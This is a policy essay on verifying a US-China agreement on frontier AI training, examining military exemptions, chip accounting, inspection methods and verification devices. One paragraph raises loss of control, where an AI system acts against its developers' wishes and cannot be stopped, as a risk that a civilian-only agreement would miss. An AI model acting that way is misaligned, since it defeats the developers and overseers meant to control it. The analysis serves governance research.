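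Talks on military AI are slow, and an agreement on frontier training might fail if it were tied to them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human. In 2025 governments were still arguing over whether to describe these weapons as "lethal". China, the United States, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word, while most other states wanted it removed because it might exclude weapons that only injure people or damage property. The word "civilian" would probably cause a similar dispute over what an agreement covers.

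Trager and colleagues propose beginning with civilian AI partly because arms control is slow, although they want military talks to proceed in parallel. They also argue that companies do most of the advanced work. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier training to become so expensive that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies.

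Commercial laboratories train China's best models, and there is no public record of the PLA training a frontier model of its own. A civilian-only agreement might therefore cover nearly all Chinese frontier training at first. It could cover less each year afterwards, because the exemption for military training would give the PLA and its suppliers a reason to build larger clusters.

Trager and colleagues hope that civilian inspections would also help test methods for military ones. Inspectors could learn to count chips and check training records at company sites before anyone asked to enter a military base. This is a sensible way to develop the technology, but it may do little to change attitudes toward military inspections. The IAEA has had an agreement with China since 1989, and there is no sign that inspections of civilian plants have led Beijing to open its nuclear weapons sites.

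### Relabelling, later military use and loss of control

If the agreement banned only civilian training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a Chinese laboratory could conduct one by having it classed as military. Under an owner-based definition, it could sell its cluster to an arms manufacturer and rent it back. Under a purpose-based definition, it would need only a letter from a PLA unit willing to sponsor the run. The same engineers would do the work in either case. Military-civil fusion would make either arrangement look normal, because officials have encouraged companies to form such partnerships for years.

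The incentive to relabel a civilian training run as military depends on how strict the civilian rules are. If companies only had to report large runs, a military label would save them some paperwork. If the agreement banned those runs, the label would be the only legal way to train a larger model, and any laboratory that wanted to do so would have a reason to look for a military sponsor.

American laboratories could do this too, since several already have Pentagon contracts. Belfield proposes a single, peaceful partnership in which the US government, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training. If the Pentagon took charge of such a project, however, a military exemption could remove most American frontier training from the agreement at once.

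Negotiators could make relabelling harder by requiring any cluster that a country had once declared to remain open to inspection, even if its owner or purpose changed. Foreign analysts would also notice if a well-known centre with 20,000 chips disappeared from the list of declared clusters. Neither safeguard would help with a new cluster that the PLA built on a base, because it would never have been on the list.

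A model's use can also change after training. A company might train a model at an inspected site, follow every rule and then send the PLA a copy. This would not defeat an agreement on frontier training, which is meant to control how developers build the most capable models and does not forbid armies from using them. If the original met the agreed safety standards, the PLA's copy would also meet them when it arrived. PLA units already download open-weight models, and inspecting training sites could not prevent that.

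The PLA could then train its copy further at an exempt site, perhaps to remove safeguards or make the model better at cyberattacks. This usually takes much less computation than the original training run. MIRI's draft would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand of the hypothetical chips could reach in three days. Even with no military exemption, an agreement that tried to control further training would have to monitor very small clusters. A narrower agreement would have to accept this risk.

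The most serious objection to a civilian-only agreement concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. If a model is capable of this, it makes little difference whether a company or a military owns the computers. MIRI's researchers would not exempt militaries because they think a single failure anywhere could be fatal.

A military project might be more dangerous than a commercial one. Trager and colleagues point out that states competing for military advantage may take large risks to gain new capabilities. Secrecy would also make outside experts less likely to spot a mistake. However, the PLA prefers to run AI on isolated networks, which could make it harder for a model to spread.

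Supporters of a civilian-only regime can reply that an agreement can be worthwhile without removing every risk. One that covered nine-tenths of frontier training could slow the race between companies and give governments more warning of dangerous capabilities. This is a good reply as long as the exempt tenth is too small for a dangerous training run.

### How many exempt chips would be too many

The number of chips that a training run needs is

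N = C / (p × u × T)

C is the number of operations in the run, p is the number of operations one chip can do each second at full speed, u is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and T is the time available in seconds.

A run of 10^27 operations would be ten times the threshold in the simple agreement. Each hypothetical chip can do 10^15 operations a second, almost exactly the speed of an Nvidia H100, but averages 40 percent of that, so it completes about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. The run would therefore take a year on about 79,000 exempt chips, or about 145 days on 200,000.

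| Exempt chips | Time for a run of 10^26 | Time for a run of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (the navy's share of the hypothetical centre) | About 2 years | About 20 years |
| 20,000 | 145 days | About 4 years |
| 79,000 | 37 days | 1 year |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days |

At full speed, 79,000 of these chips would provide 79 EFLOPS, a tenth of the AI computing capacity that China reported in mid-2025. An agreement could cover nine-tenths of that capacity and still leave enough outside for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. This assumes that the PLA could link the exempt chips well enough to work as one machine. If the chips were spread across dozens of bases, the run would probably take longer.

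An exemption would therefore need a cap on how much computing power each country may keep outside the agreement. Exempting the navy's 4,000 chips would be almost harmless at the higher threshold, because they would take 20 years to reach it and nobody plans a training run that long. But if there were no cap, a government could put 200,000 chips on military land without breaking any rule.

Negotiators would have to express the cap in operations per second, since half as many chips could do the same work if each were twice as fast. They would also have to keep lowering it. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if training a certain model in a year takes 79,000 chips today, it would take about 26,000 next year and fewer than 9,000 the year after.

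A cap would reveal less than a full declaration. If the limit were 20,000 chips, foreign governments would know only that the PLA had no more than that, and the true number could be 3,000 or 19,000. Beijing might accept a public limit if it was comfortably above what the PLA needed.

Confirming that the PLA had kept to the limit would be much harder. Counting the chips at military sites would require the foreign inspectors or instruments that the exemption was meant to keep out. Alternatively, inspectors could use chip accounting, which means working out how many chips the country has and subtracting those they have counted at civilian sites.

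Estimating the military's chips by subtracting the civilian count from the national total can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose China has about a million AI chips, foreign estimates of this total could be off by 5 percent either way, and inspectors count exactly 960,000 at civilian sites. The best estimate of the military's share is 40,000, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 90,000. With 90,000 chips, the PLA could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in less than eleven months. Smuggled chips would make the estimate less reliable, because neither customs records nor manufacturers' sales figures would show where they had gone.

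If subtraction left this much doubt, Washington would ask to see the exempt sites after all. This would be far less than a full inspection, since chips can be counted without seeing job records or learning what the navy is researching. But the PLA would have to let someone, or some instrument, confirm how much computing power it had and perhaps where.

How uncomfortable this would be depends on the training threshold. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 20,000 chips would leave the PLA plenty of room and give other governments about four years' warning. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the cap would have to stay below 7,900 chips to keep a run from finishing within a year. That cap would allow about two clusters the size of NUDT's, so inspectors would need to know fairly accurately how many such clusters the PLA has.

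## Ways to check military-linked sites without exposing their secrets

An agreement that exempts military sites needs a way to check how many chips the exemption covers. One that includes mixed sites needs a way for inspectors to work near the navy's racks without learning military secrets. The sceptic's fourth premise is false if some method can do either on terms the PLA would accept. The proposed methods either move military work away from where inspectors go or limit what inspectors learn when they are near it.

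### Moving the military users out

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons, which inspectors might see on their way in. Governments could do this without waiting for an agreement.

For a mixed site, the same logic means moving the military users out. This needs no new technology, but it works much better for military users with their own racks than for remote customers, who have no equipment there to move. A cloud company could keep military accounts in a separate region, but this would be hard to enforce because shell companies buy computing for the PLA.

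Separation would be expensive for a state that wants its civilian and military sectors to share resources. Suppose the naval institute at the hypothetical centre normally needs 4,000 chips but wants 10,000 for a few weeks before a major exercise. While it shares the building, it can borrow 6,000 from the laboratory. In a separate building, it would have to wait longer for results or buy 6,000 more chips that sat idle most of the year. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, those chips would cost $180 million. American export controls might also make them hard to get.

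Beijing could keep military and civilian users apart in peacetime without abandoning military-civil fusion altogether, and it could still requisition the laboratory's chips in a war. A sudden loss of access would at least warn inspectors that this might be happening. Washington would also have to change course, since it has offered developers land on Air Force bases for AI data centres.

### Counting chips from the factory

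Once the navy has its own building, other governments will want to know how many chips are in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, whereas developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

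Each factory would report the chips it made, and a register would record every chip's owner and location until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would check the register at civilian sites, and the number of chips not accounted for there would be the most the military could have.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of finding every one. If 5 percent of the laboratory's 16,000 registered chips had gone elsewhere, a random check of 60 serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Catching a 1 percent loss with the same confidence would take about 300 checks. The labels could be cheap. Harack and colleagues mention glitter set in adhesive, which forms a pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare on their next visit.

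Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The navy could show that its chips were still in a certain region without identifying the base. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The timing method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and current chips may not protect that key well enough against a government.

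Counting chips at the factory would reduce the large error in estimates of the national total, but only for new chips. China's existing stock, including smuggled chips, would remain uncertain for years. A factory count would also reveal China's chip output, which Beijing would rather hide from American export-control officials. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests testing such tools in export enforcement before using them in an AI agreement. This would give engineers experience, but China might be wary of a tool that Washington had first used to deny it chips.

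Chip accounting is the best available method for checking military-run sites because it gives an upper bound on their computing power without requiring inspectors to enter, although it cannot show what the chips are doing.

### Letting inspectors in on narrow terms

Some military users will refuse to move, and some clusters are already on bases. Managed access at these sites could be fairly simple. Labels and screens would be covered. Inspectors would follow an agreed route with an escort, count the chips, compare some serial numbers with the register and examine the cables leaving the room.

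Inspectors could learn more by visiting a site during construction, before there is anything secret inside. Baker and colleagues borrow this idea from nuclear inspectors, who check a plant's design as it is built to make sure it has no hidden rooms. On a military base, inspectors might instead watch by video and direct the host's camera through the building. This would keep them from seeing any aircraft on the base, but they would have to rely more on the host's word about what the camera was showing.

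*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would miss a job that started after they left.

Inspectors could rule out a large training run in the navy's room without learning what the chips compute. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can answer text queries with much less traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* therefore proposes dividing chips into groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the connections and make sure nobody changed them, without seeing any code.

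One group of 128 hypothetical chips would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The navy's 4,000 chips would form 32 groups, and slow connections between the groups would keep them from working efficiently as one machine. The researchers think this setup would require only minor changes to existing technology.

The navy might still object, because large physics simulations can also need fast connections between many chips. New training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective. But for a military user that mainly runs finished models, the limit is probably the least intrusive check available, and it would work at both mixed and military-run sites that inspectors could enter occasionally.

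### A device that reports only the result

The laboratory's chips need fast connections, so inspectors would have to check its work another way. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both governments have inspected and continue to guard.

The devices would sit in the network equipment that carries data between groups of chips. Each device would calculate a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters, from each piece of data it sees. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but if the owner later produces the data, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the strings match. The foreign government would receive the strings, and the operator would keep the data.

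Later, the operator would send encrypted records to the jointly guarded centre, preferably in a neutral country. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the strings, test them against the agreement's rules, release the result and delete the records. Neither government could read them. The operator could ask for a delay of several months to make any leaked information less useful, but a long delay would also give a cheat more time.

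The system would reveal much less than letting an inspector read the laboratory's files. The timing of the strings might still show when a cluster was busy, so the devices would probably have to send them on a fixed schedule. The system could test only rules that engineers can express in software. It would also struggle to check work that used outside tools such as the internet, and it would provide no information about a cluster with no devices installed.

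Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. They expect the whole system to take longer, judging that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, in less than two years, but that most other methods would need years of research.

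Those timelines begin only once someone funds the work. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for secure devices of this kind in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a broader range of hardware. Together, the two sums would pay for about a tenth of one 145-day training run at the hypothetical centre.

The jointly guarded centre is the least certain part. Builders could start at once, but Harack and colleagues know of no publicly available way to secure such a building against the most capable governments. If nobody finds one, the PLA would be right to keep its records out of the building.

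For military-run sites, Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small cluster inside a shipping container. Both governments would inspect it, then the PLA would seal it and take it to a secret location. Devices inside would keep reporting whether anyone had opened the container and whether its chips were being used within the rules. The readings might reveal the location, and a broken chip could not be repaired until the container returned for inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. The approach might work best if the armed forces used containers only to run finished models and did all their large-scale training at known sites.

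### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification because any one method may fail. Each layer is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, check compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is | Use where the PLA is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Early versions exist but are probably breakable | Poor while each side distrusts the other's chips |
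| Network devices | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs major engineering | Possible if the data stays in a secure room |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Some technical problems unsolved | Possible for a rough check on the amount of computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Nearly ready | Poor |
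| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Nearly ready | Poor |
| National intelligence | Governments collect evidence themselves | In use | Needs no consent, but the evidence is hard to share |

Checks that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes, could start soonest. They suit commercial laboratories, where many people work on a large model and could report violations. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. But Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programmes will not work for armed forces or secret government projects, because the state can choose loyal staff and threaten the others. In the first years of an agreement, the most readily available checks would therefore be weakest where the PLA was involved.

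Even imprecise sensors could be useful. If they left 5 percent of the computing at the hypothetical centre unexplained, that would equal the work of 1,000 chips, which would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Across a country with a million such chips, however, 5 percent would equal 50,000 chips. A government that could combine that unexplained capacity could reach the threshold in about 58 days.

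Two imperfect checks can be much stronger together. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20 percent chance of defeating one check and a 5 percent chance of defeating the other, which leaves a 1 percent chance of defeating both. This holds only if the checks are independent, and two devices from the same factory might share a flaw. Extra devices at declared centres also wouldn't help if the cheat was using an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will attack the weakest part of the system.

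### Whose hardware would both sides trust?

China could fear that an American device was spying on its computers, and the United States could fear that a Chinese device was reporting false data. These concerns are strongest for security features built into AI chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Engineers have no known way to inspect them all without destroying the chip, and they cannot prove that the next chip is identical to the one they destroyed. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a particular problem for checks between the United States and China.

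Replacing the chips would be difficult. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the two governments would still have to agree on who made the replacements.

Separate devices are more promising because they do not need to be fast. Manufacturers could use older, larger chip designs that engineers can examine. American and Chinese teams could design the devices together, as American and Soviet teams did with equipment for nuclear inspections. They could publish the design, watch the production line and take apart a random sample.

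Sampling would not fully reassure the PLA, because one altered device in the right place might be enough to steal secrets. The operator could also control the only cable out of the device. If the cable carried one yes-or-no answer a day, even a device built for spying could send only 365 bits a year, less than a typical sentence of text. That would be enough for a device that checks whether a seal is intact, but a device that sends commitments would need a higher limit.

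Harack and colleagues raise another possibility, in which each government installs a device of its own design and both devices calculate strings from the same data. If the strings didn't match, both governments would be alerted. Only the host's device would keep a copy of the data, and neither side would have to trust the other's hardware. Nobody has yet shown that this would work at the speed of a large cluster.

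A similar division of control could protect the computers that repeat parts of a training run. Baker and colleagues propose letting the inspecting government supply and operate the chips while the host controls the room and everything that leaves it. If the laboratory used Huawei chips and the inspectors insisted on American ones, Chinese engineers might have to rewrite the code, and the results might not match exactly. The inspectors would have to allow for small differences, which would make some false declarations harder to spot.

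Distrust of hardware is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the AI chips themselves, but a weaker reason not to rely on simple devices placed beside them. It matters least for counting chips, checking cables and moving the navy out.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Satellites and other national technical means would remain necessary because a device can monitor only the site where it is installed. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to the six layers, since a determined government might defeat these methods. The methods are still useful because avoiding detection costs money and involves more people and suppliers, any of whom might leave evidence.

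Harack and colleagues suggest comparing declared sites with electricity grid data. Unexplained demand for power could show analysts where to look. A full map of the grid would itself be sensitive, so they propose making the comparison inside the jointly guarded centre. Even then, a government could learn more than intended by choosing its questions carefully.

A challenge inspection could settle some of these suspicions. The agreement could limit inspectors on a military base to one question, such as whether a particular building held more AI chips than the PLA had declared. This limit would be much easier for the PLA to accept than a search for anything suspicious, but the challenger would still have to choose the right building.

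If a gap in the chip register or a device that stopped reporting triggered a visit automatically, negotiators would need to set the trigger carefully, because AI chips often break down. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments respond to unclear evidence in stages, first asking for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown or limited penalties.

No combination of these methods can prove that China has no secret cluster. But chip accounting can put an upper limit on how large one might be, and challenge inspections can check the most likely locations.

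### One mixed site, from declaration to result

Suppose the navy stays in the hypothetical centre, and the agreement requires China to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP. The operator moves the navy's 4,000 chips into a locked hall and divides them into groups of 128, with slow connections between the groups. China then declares the address and all 20,000 chips, listing 4,000 as having a restricted user without naming the navy. The laboratory reports one run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and says it used the rest of its computing to serve customers.

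On their first visit, inspectors count the laboratory's chips and check 60 serial numbers. They walk through the navy's hall with an escort, count the covered racks and seal the network connections. Engineers from both countries install devices on the laboratory's side. Over the next year, these devices send out strings, and the operator keeps the underlying records.

The jointly guarded centre then checks a random selection of the records. It repeats short sections of the declared run and confirms that the remaining work was too small or too different to be part of another large run. Both governments receive the same result.

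| Stage | What the foreign government learns | What China learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The address, the number of chips and the restricted user's share | The same facts about American sites, if the agreement is reciprocal | The navy's name and projects |
| First visit | Whether the count is right, and how the building is laid out | Which racks and serial numbers the inspectors chose | Everything stored on the computers |
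| Monitoring | Whether the devices and seals are intact | The same | The laboratory's data and the navy's job records |
| Final test | Whether the laboratory kept the rule | The same | The model, its training data and the inspectors' private test questions |

Washington would probably guess who the restricted user was, and it would know that user's maximum computing power. If the PLA found even that unacceptable, it could move the chips to a base, where foreign governments would have to use the chip register to estimate how many chips were there.

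If the two governments signed such an agreement in 2027, they could begin with declarations, visits and slow connections, but the devices and the jointly guarded centre would probably take years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* argues that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. At first, the laboratory would therefore have to show inspectors more of its records and let them question more of its staff, which would put its commercial secrets at risk. The navy could avoid similar scrutiny as long as its simulations could run on slow connections. Otherwise, it would have to open its job records to inspectors or leave the building.
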